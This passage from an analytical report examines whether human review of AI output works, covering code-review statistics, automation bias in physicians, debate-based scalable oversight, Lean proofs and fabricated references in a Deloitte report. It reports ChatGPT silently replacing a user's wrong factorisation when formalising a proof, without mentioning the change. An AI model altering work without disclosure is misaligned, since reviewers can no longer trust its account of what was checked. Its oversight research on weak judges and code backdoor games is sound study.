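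These percentages don't show the growth in volume. The table applies them to the number of pull requests, with early 2025 set to 100, so its figures are approximate.

| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

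People commented on more pull requests than before. But the median reviewer still left comments in only about three reviews a month, while approving twice as many changes without comment. This supports the critics' premise that a reviewer's time does not grow with output. Of the 210 additional pull requests, reviewers approved 96 without comment, and 88 received no human review.

A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, especially if an AI reviewer had already prompted the author to fix the obvious problems. Part of the decline was also company policy, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of to a human reviewer.

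There is little sign that people approved AI-written code carelessly when they did review it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled pull requests were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company kept up with the volume mainly by letting work bypass its careful reviewers. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

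### Why the size of AI's effect is uncertain

To estimate how much AI itself increased output, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using it in different months. Suppose a developer starts in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, perhaps because they are responding to the target. The method credits AI only with the difference:

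*effect of starting to use AI = 1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18, or 18%*

The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design. Because developers started using AI on many different dates, an event that affects the whole company in one month is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the usage levels of April 2026.

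The calculation assumes that, without AI, the developers who adopted it would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But the starting dates were not random. An ambitious developer might start using AI and decide to work longer hours in the same month, and productive people may use AI more because they have more work to do. The estimated average gain from adoption ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and one of the lower estimates is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers are therefore confident that AI raised output but do not claim to know exactly how much.

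The researchers are even more cautious about review, which they only describe, because their data are a single series of monthly company-wide figures with no comparison group. The fall from 89% to 68% coincided with the surge in AI-written code. A shortage of reviewers is the obvious explanation, but the staggered comparison does not test it. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and the researchers regard its productivity gains as an upper bound.

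### What reviewers say they now look for

The company's records show how many changes people reviewed but not what they were looking for. Newman and colleagues asked Microsoft developers about this in their interviews and survey. Of the 322 who answered the relevant items, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Most (56%) also said they put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

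The optimists could cite this as the division of labour they hoped for. One interviewee said that automating the low-level checks makes room for "much richer higher-level review". But reviewers may also look only at the design because they have no time to read the code line by line. The same interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Several survey answers fit this second explanation. 47% of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 19% said they did so less often. More than half felt more drained by review and had less patience for it.

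The shift towards design also reduces safety, because a small detail can do great damage. In the pump example, a reviewer who thinks about design would probably ask what the screen shows when a sensor fails, but could easily miss the longer alarm delay. One Microsoft interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people normally view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

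The survey also bears on whether a reviewer is a second barrier. Among respondents who compared past and present, 49% said they now meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change more often, and 26% said less often. Interviewees used to review code more lightly when they knew that the author's code usually worked. They can't rely on that when they don't know how much of the code the author has looked at, and one interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's work.

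Respondents also reported some improvements. Pull requests whose descriptions lacked context had become less common for 47% of them and more common for 20%. They also reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer authors who ignored comments. The interviewees were more pessimistic, possibly because Newman and colleagues had recruited most of them for their heavy review loads. If so, the people who review the most are the worst affected.

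Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users did, and none of the researchers' three other measures of contact with AI review was associated with less difficulty. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload drives people to adopt AI review, in which case the same developers might have struggled even more without it. The queue can also grow even as each review gets faster, if changes arrive quickly enough.

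Answers about the other purposes of review were mixed. Sixty-two per cent said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring. But only slightly more respondents agreed (43%) than disagreed (38%) that review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, and the difference could be chance.

### Who merges without review in public AI projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They wanted evidence for their proposal that auditors should test whether researchers understand the work they accept from AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks of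 submission.

They recognised AI-written changes by the traces that tools leave, such as a line naming Claude Code in the change record. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. Many uses of AI leave none, so the group without detected AI also contains AI-written code, which probably blurs the comparison. The table shows data for June 2026, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

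| Group | Merged pull requests | Reviewed, counting each pull request equally | Reviewed, weighting projects by contributors | Merged without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 33,535 | 79% | 78% | about 7,100 |
| AI detected | 9,697 | 71% | 78% | about 2,800 |
| High-volume accounts | 7,781 | 20% | 44% | about 6,200 |

When each pull request counts equally, people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points over the whole period. The gap disappears in an average of project review rates that gives more weight to projects with more regular contributors. Suppose one project has 10 contributors and merges 900 AI-written changes, of which people review 65%. Another has 50 contributors and merges 100, of which people review 90%. The review rate is 67.5% if each change counts equally, but about 86% if each project's rate is weighted by its number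 of contributors.

*counting each change equally = (585 + 90) ÷ 1,000 = 67.5%*

*weighting by contributors = (10 × 65% + 50 × 90%) ÷ 60 = 85.8%*

Both results are correct. The second describes review practice on a typical contributor's project, and it suggests that most teams review AI-written code about as often as other code. The first matters more for how many errors get through, because any unreviewed change can contain an error, however small the project's team.

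The lowest human review rates belong to 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators", which suggests people running many AI agents at once, but they define the group only by volume and infer nothing about its use of AI. A few accounts were already this prolific in early 2024. People reviewed about half of the group's merged changes then and 20% in June 2026. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the fall comes from projects that were new or inactive earlier.

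These few accounts nevertheless explain most of the overall decline. The published monthly figures imply that the share of merged changes that somebody reviewed fell from 77% in March 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it fell only from 78% to 77%. These accounts merged 15% of all changes in June 2026 but 39% of the unreviewed ones. Nobody classified these changes by content, so many may be routine updates that hardly needed review.

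Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines, down from about 4 in early 2024 to 1.8 for changes without detected AI and 1.4 for those with it. Part of the drop is due to larger changes. The average reviewed pull request had about 370 lines in March 2024, and by June 2026 it had about 600 without detected AI and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed pull request fell less, from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups.

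The earlier finding by Agarwal and colleagues, that only about 14% of merged AI-written changes lacked human review by early 2026, looks better than these figures. But they used a different sample of projects, and such results depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. In their data, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding share for human-written ones was 21.5%. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

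### What a stable revert rate can mean

If less human review let more bad code through, developers would probably undo, or revert, more changes after merging them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Within a week of such a change, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository about five percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened pull requests for new features more often, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

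Less human review may have done no harm, either because AI reviewers and automatic tests catch what people used to catch or because the unread changes were the safe ones. It may instead have done harm that is slow or invisible. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it.

Suppose that every 1,000 changes contain ten loud errors, which crash the program, and ten quiet ones, such as an alarm that goes off too late. Reviewers and tests miss the loud errors, but users report them within a day and developers revert all ten. Careful reviewers used to catch seven of the quiet errors, but hurried reviewers catch only two. The number of quiet errors in use therefore rises from three to eight per 1,000 changes, while the revert rate stays at ten per 1,000.

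AI may also have changed the choice between undoing a change and patching it, because it makes patches easier to write. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at the company, faster than new features (2.1 times). He et al. had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. They regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out harm that appears more slowly.

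Revert rates can still reveal something, as they did for Meta's self-approved changes, which the company reversed about twice as often as ordinary ones.

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest relevant data set, 3.52 million changes at Google, with a focus on C++. Google's systems record which characters came from AI while developers are writing, so the researchers did not have to guess from the finished code. Developers reverted AI-written C++ at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written C++. But build failures were about 1.3 times as frequent, and so were findings by sanitizers, which are tools that detect memory errors and similar faults in a running program. Reviewers also started 1.92 times as many discussions that blocked a change until the author had resolved them.

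The low revert rate is hard to interpret because Google's reviewers objected to AI-written code nearly twice as often, and reverts reflect only the errors that remained after review. It is compatible with human review working well, but cannot show what would happen if Google removed the reviewers.

### Harm that reverts would miss

Security flaws, outages and maintenance costs could distinguish the two interpretations. If less human review does no harm, these should not rise faster in unreviewed code than in similar reviewed code. If the harm is slow to appear, they should rise over months or years while reverts stay flat.

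According to Tran and colleagues, AI-written C++ at Google increased the use of computing resources by 5–8%, partly because it copied data unnecessarily and used hand-written loops where faster standard functions existed. No user would report such a fault, and a developer would have little reason to revert it. The inefficiency cost money and endangered no one, but it got through one of the more thorough review systems in the industry.

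*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) covers 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 public repositories. Automatic analysis of the code before and after each change identified the problems it introduced, including security issues, correctness errors and "code smells", patterns that make a program harder to maintain. Of the problems tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. They remained despite any review and later editing, although many may be trivial. Attributing them to weaker review would require the same figure for human-written code in the same projects, and separate figures for changes that a person had and had not read.

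The evidence on outages is more alarming but less reliable. Faros, which sells a platform for tracking the work of engineering teams, reports that production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, based on two years of data on 22,000 developers. A company that once had one incident per 100 pull requests would now have about 3.4. If this is right, failures can multiply while reverts barely change. But Faros has a commercial interest in the problem, and teams may have started to record more incidents. A rise over time does not show that AI-written code caused the failures, let alone that a human reviewer would have stopped them.

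An older survey is consistent with this. Google Cloud (2025) found that organisations that used more AI had less stable software delivery, and attributed this to a growing volume of changes in organisations without strong automated testing and quick feedback. The survey for Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) ran in June and July 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

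Outages traced to individual AI-written changes would be more direct evidence. For each outage, a company would need to record which change caused it, whether AI wrote that change and whether anybody read it first. Some companies already have much of this information. Meta has the incident data behind its risk model and knows which changes went live without a human reviewer. A fair comparison would have to match read and unread changes by risk. Companies skip human review for the changes they consider safest, and these would cause fewer outages even if reviewers caught nothing.

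## Can people judge work they could not have produced?

Review logs record whether a person looked at an output, but not whether that person would have recognised a serious mistake in it. Critics argue that reviewers often know less than sound judgement requires, and this matters most for work the reviewer could not have done alone. Human confirmation can still work there if judging the output takes much less skill than producing it, which is true of only some outputs.

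### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check the answer 83 and 97 by multiplying them. The check doesn't require the skill needed to find the numbers, and it works the same whether they came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. A doctor's opinion on the cause of a patient's chest pain can't be checked this way. A second doctor has to weigh the same symptoms and test results, and one who could not have reached the right diagnosis is unlikely to notice a wrong one.

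Most professional work falls somewhere between these examples. The table runs from the easiest output to check to the hardest.

| Output | Quick check | What the quick check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in a language that software can check | Run the proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people take it to say |
| Program code | Run the tests | Behaviour that nobody tested or specified |
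| Statistical analysis | Repeat the calculation on the same data | Whether the data and the method suit the question |
| Diagnosis | A decisive test, such as a biopsy, where one exists | Every case without such a test, which the reviewer has to diagnose again |
| Long-term plan | Check the sums and the deadlines | Whether the plan will work |

An output's place in the table depends on what comes with it. An ordinary written proof would be near the bottom, because a reader has to follow every step. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from First Proof, a mathematics challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American reported that, in a round that included ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, paid experts met at Harvard for two days of intensive grading, whereas a typical proof takes half a year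 or more to get through peer review. If someone translates the same proof into a language that software can check, it moves to the top.

The knowledge needed to check an output can also differ from the knowledge needed to produce it. Suppose a language model analyses the plant's near misses and finds that the night shift has twice as many as the day shift. A reviewer can repeat the calculation and get the same ratio. But the night shift may only be reporting more of its near misses, because its supervisor insists on written reports and the day supervisor does not. A statistician from outside the plant might miss this and approve the analysis, while a shift worker with no statistical training would object at once.

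### Doctors who received wrong advice

Researchers can write medical cases with known answers and give doctors wrong advice about them without endangering a patient. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who see erroneous recommendations with physicians who see error-free ones, and lets both groups decide whether to use the model. Because both groups have access to the model, a difference between them measures the effect of the errors rather than the effect of working with AI. Every participant had received AI training, so the trial can test whether trained physicians remain vulnerable to automation bias, but not how much the training helped.

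*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial involving some of the same researchers, again recruited physicians with AI training. Its 72 participants evaluated six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The trial tested whether a behavioural nudge, a small change that steers people without forcing them, would make physicians look harder at the advice most likely to be wrong. This suggests the researchers did not believe that training had solved the problem.

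The clearest figures come from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, believing that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

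In the table, a rating counts as a caught error if it was correct despite a wrong suggestion. The last column converts the catch rate into a risk reduction factor.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8 |

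Expertise therefore only partly protected the radiologists. The most experienced group caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but still got over half of these mammograms wrong. The factors may be slightly too low, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose a different wrong category counts as having missed the error. The errors were much more frequent than a hospital would accept in a product it used, and because of the prevalence effect, people would probably notice rarer errors less often.

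The suggestions in this experiment were plain categories with no text, whereas a language model can also argue for its answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent, confident language could plausibly make automation bias worse, but this is untested. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered, saw a model's response and answered again. After a biased response, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The physicians also rated the biased responses lower, so they seem to have noticed a problem but been unable to correct it. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the main odds ratio runs from about 6 to over 5,800. Also, an unchanged answer is a good result if the first answer was correct.

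*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. In other research it cites, juniors and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often. People also deferred more when an output was harder to verify. If this holds outside medicine, people will rely on AI most for the outputs at the bottom of the first table, which they are least able to check.

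Experts can also make too little use of a model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. The physicians who could consult it gained almost nothing, either because they did not obtain its best answers or because they did not accept them.

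### AI critics and debaters

A reviewer can reject a proof after finding one wrong step, but has to check every step before approving it. A critic can therefore help the reviewer by pointing to one step and explaining why it fails, since judging an objection is often easier than finding it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Critiques and debate both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

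By 2022, researchers had begun testing whether AI could help people judge work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers, and that other experiments in 2022 tested whether a model could help non-experts approach expert judgement. In 2025, researchers compared oversight methods in four games: the deception game Mafia, debate, a game involving hidden backdoors in code, and war games. They measured skill in Elo points, which are used in chess to predict results from the gap between two players' ratings. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

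Because of that decline, anyone who counts an overseer as a barrier cannot carry this year's catch rate over to next year's model unless the overseer has improved as well.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested three ways for a weaker judge to score a stronger model's answers during that model's training. The judge saw the answer alone, heard one adviser argue for it, or heard a debate. Debate helped, but the judge stands in for a human supervisor during training, whose task differs from that of a person approving an output at a plant.

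*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies a situation closer to human confirmation. People and weaker language models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to assess. The experimenters controlled for judges who already knew the answers and for models whose training data contained them. Human judges corrected their mistakes after the debates. The weaker models did not improve comparably in most settings, and some became less accurate.

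The two papers disagree about weaker AI judges, possibly because their tasks differed. The result for human judges is encouraging, but it is based on ten discoveries and on judges who had time to follow an argument. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each output could not follow a debate about it. Experiments like these also use questions with known answers, so researchers can ensure that one debater defends the correct answer. If both systems share a misunderstanding in real use, the judge can only choose between two wrong answers.

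Mathematicians have already met this problem with AI critics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a conjecture from 2022, which OpenAI's Codex then reviewed. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing mathematics, later found a major error. Tang had GPT-6 Pro fix it, and ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and found no problems. OSVerify then found a second error, and the proof failed again. The models that wrote and reviewed the proof were all OpenAI products, and a mathematician who had treated the three favourable reviews as independent checks would have accepted a false proof.

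The same notes report that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. These cases show experts confirming errors they had not found themselves, but because they include only successful catches, they do not give a catch rate.

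### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians call the translation into such a language formalisation. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and from results Lean has already checked. A reader can then accept the theorem without understanding the proof or trusting its author, provided the proof adds no axioms and does not contain "sorry", the word that tells Lean to skip a missing step.

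Formal proofs can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026 with formal proofs of all ten results. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read the formal statements and skip the arguments.

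Someone competent still has to read the statements. Suppose the pump plant orders a formal proof that "the alarm sounds whenever a sensor fails", but the formal definition of failure covers only readings outside the normal range. A sensor that stops sending data does not count as failed, so the proof is valid even if no alarm sounds and the screen keeps showing the old reading.

Even specialists get such statements wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorem statements from a leading journal that people formalised and reviewed. Several AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements (22%). In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For example, "every positive whole number has a prime divisor" is false unless 1 is excluded. FormalConjectures,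 a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this sort by October 2026.

A formal proof may also differ from the written argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple theorem:

*if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1*

Researchers gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that rests on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true, but Lean checked the corrected proof, so its approval does not show whether the user's argument was valid.

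Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the written proof controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

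A mathematician can then probably trust the theorem, though the paper still needs refereeing. In a safety case, the gap between the explanation and what the software checked could do more harm. An engineer who approves shutdown logic after reading a clear explanation may have understood something other than the logic the software checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians who wanted to referee the results had to use their own time.

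A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

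By late November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the more than half that lack a formal proof. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts at once, 2.4% of the total. By late November mathematicians had corrected or challenged others, and some of the faults invalidated a paper's conclusions. The error rate is therefore at least 2.4%, and its true value will stay unknown until people have read the rest.

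Reading the manuscripts is slow even for specialists. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. An article by a mathematician at Monash University, reprinted in Superinteressante, describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for useful ideas and left their validity for later study.

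OpenAI was more cautious with its claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Since October it has held back the model's 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This is human confirmation in the strict sense, but none of the members could have written the proof they are judging in the time the model took.

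### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on 4 July 2025. In August, Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out errors in it. He recognised them because the report attributed invented work to his colleagues.

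Deloitte admitted that it had used AI in a report and agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes how the original contained three academic references that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The version that replaced it on 3 October dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. The original had passed whatever checks the firm and the department applied before publication.

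Nobody needed special expertise to find these errors. If a report has 150 references and looking one up takes four minutes, checking them all takes ten hours, a tiny part of the cost of an A$440,000 project. The failure therefore supports the critics' premises about time and incentives more than their premise about knowledge. Even an output that is easy to check can go unchecked, and the people who approved this one may have assumed that a colleague had checked it.

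The references were also easier to check than the rest of the report. In PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report*, Rudge argues that nobody can trust the report's recommendations, because they rest on a flawed method that Deloitte did not originally disclose. Deloitte could correct the reference list in weeks, but someone would have had to redo much of the review to decide whether its conclusions about the penalty system were sound. An invented reference is still useful to a reader, because it is easy to find and suggests that nobody checked the harder parts either.

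### Plans whose errors appear later

No proof checker can verify a plan, and its references may all be genuine even if the plan is bad. Suppose a language model writes a maintenance plan that doubles the time between bearing inspections, and that this raises each pump's yearly risk of a seized bearing from 1% to 3%. The plan saves money from the first month. After a year on one pump, there is a 97% chance that the bearing has not seized and the approver has seen only evidence in the plan's favour.

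Trying the plan on more pumps helps less than one might expect. If the plant has 20 pumps, the chance of at least one seizure within a year is:

*new plan: 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%*

*old plan: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%*

A manager cannot tell whether the plan or bad luck caused a seizure, and learns little when none occurs. Critics conclude that approving such a plan means forecasting its results, and that the approver may be worse at this than the system that wrote the plan.

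Defenders of human confirmation reply that nobody has to approve a ten-year plan all at once. The plant could first try the longer interval on three pumps that have spares. Its engineers would write down beforehand how much bearing wear they expect after six months, then measure the wear at that point. Wear develops before a bearing seizes, so the measurement could expose an error in the plan while it is still harmless. The approver would then compare a number with a prediction, which takes far less skill than judging the whole plan. If the wear were too high, the plant would go back to the old interval.

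This works when a plan's errors show up early and the old arrangement is still available. A plant that dismisses its inspectors in the first year cannot easily return to frequent inspections, and returning to them would not repair a pump that has already seized. Reversal is also harder once other people rely on the work. OpenAI could withdraw its three faulty manuscripts within a day partly because the two that depended on the first were in the same collection. It could not have withdrawn work by outside mathematicians that built on them.

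Some hazards show no early signs. A plan that weakens the protection against a fault that occurs once in 30 years will probably go well in its first stages, just as a sound plan would. The approver then has to find the weakness by reading the plan and asking what could go wrong, without any results to check it against.

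## Do AI reviewers strengthen the human check or replace it?

When a person lacks the time or knowledge to judge an output, another AI system can review it first. This is already common in software development. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, an AI reviewer checked 84% of pull requests in April 2026. If the AI and the person catch different errors, together they stop more than either would alone. But the person adds little if both miss the same errors, or if the person stops checking because the AI review was favourable.

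### Two field studies on GitHub

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 2,456 pull requests that coding agents had written for public projects. Each had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, and they sorted them by who had commented.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
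| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Both, mostly AI reviewers | 117 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for the low merge rate in the first row. They searched the comments on the 98 pull requests from that row that closed without merging, using keywords about crashes, security flaws, design problems and similar faults. In 59 of the 98, no more than 30% of the comments raised such a fault. The average share was below 60% for 12 of the 13 review tools.

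The keyword method counts a useful comment as noise if it uses other words. More seriously, the researchers calculated this ratio only for abandoned changes, so we cannot tell whether the comments on merged changes were any better. People may also have ignored changes that no maintainer wanted, which would explain both why they did not comment and why the changes were not merged. A low merge rate is not necessarily bad, since an AI reviewer may rightly persuade a team to drop a dangerous change.

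GitHub released its own AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025, and maintainers adopted it at different times. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the adoption dates for a staggered comparison like the one He and colleagues made. They followed 689 maintainers who adopted the tool and 1,902 who did not, from March 2024 to February 2026.

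After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level. They also became smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines. Pull requests from bots kept rising. Most of these bots are programs that submit routine changes by fixed rules, not AI agents.

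Xu and colleagues also compared how quickly maintainers merged changes, using a hazard ratio in which a value above 1 means faster merging. For changes that Copilot had reviewed, the ratio was 1.042 if a person had submitted them and 0.785 if a bot had. In a separate model that accounts for size, Copilot's reviews were associated with about 16% faster merging for a change of average size. This advantage shrank by about 2 percentage points with each doubling of the added lines, so it would disappear only for changes more than 100 times the average size.

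Maintainers decided whether to adopt the tool, and those who expected a busy year may have been more likely to adopt it. The sample also contains only active Python projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that AI reviewers give maintainers less to look at. Neither field study counted the serious errors that got past the reviewers, so neither provides a catch rate.

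### Verdicts checked against hidden tests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave five models finished code without naming its author and asked whether it was correct. They could count errors because the original developers' tests, hidden from the AI, showed whether the code worked. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

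A lenient reviewer of this kind catches between 5% and 23% of faulty work, which gives a risk reduction factor of 1.3 at best. A strict one rejects so much sound work that the person working with it would probably learn to ignore its objections. Agents gained more from a reliable outside check. When they were told that a hidden test had failed and had one chance to repair the code, they completed 59% of 20-step projects, up from 51%.

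An AI reviewer that rewrites an output can also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 116 programming problems. Another model reviewed each solution by reading alone and submitted a final version. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the result.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Repaired | Broken |
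|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

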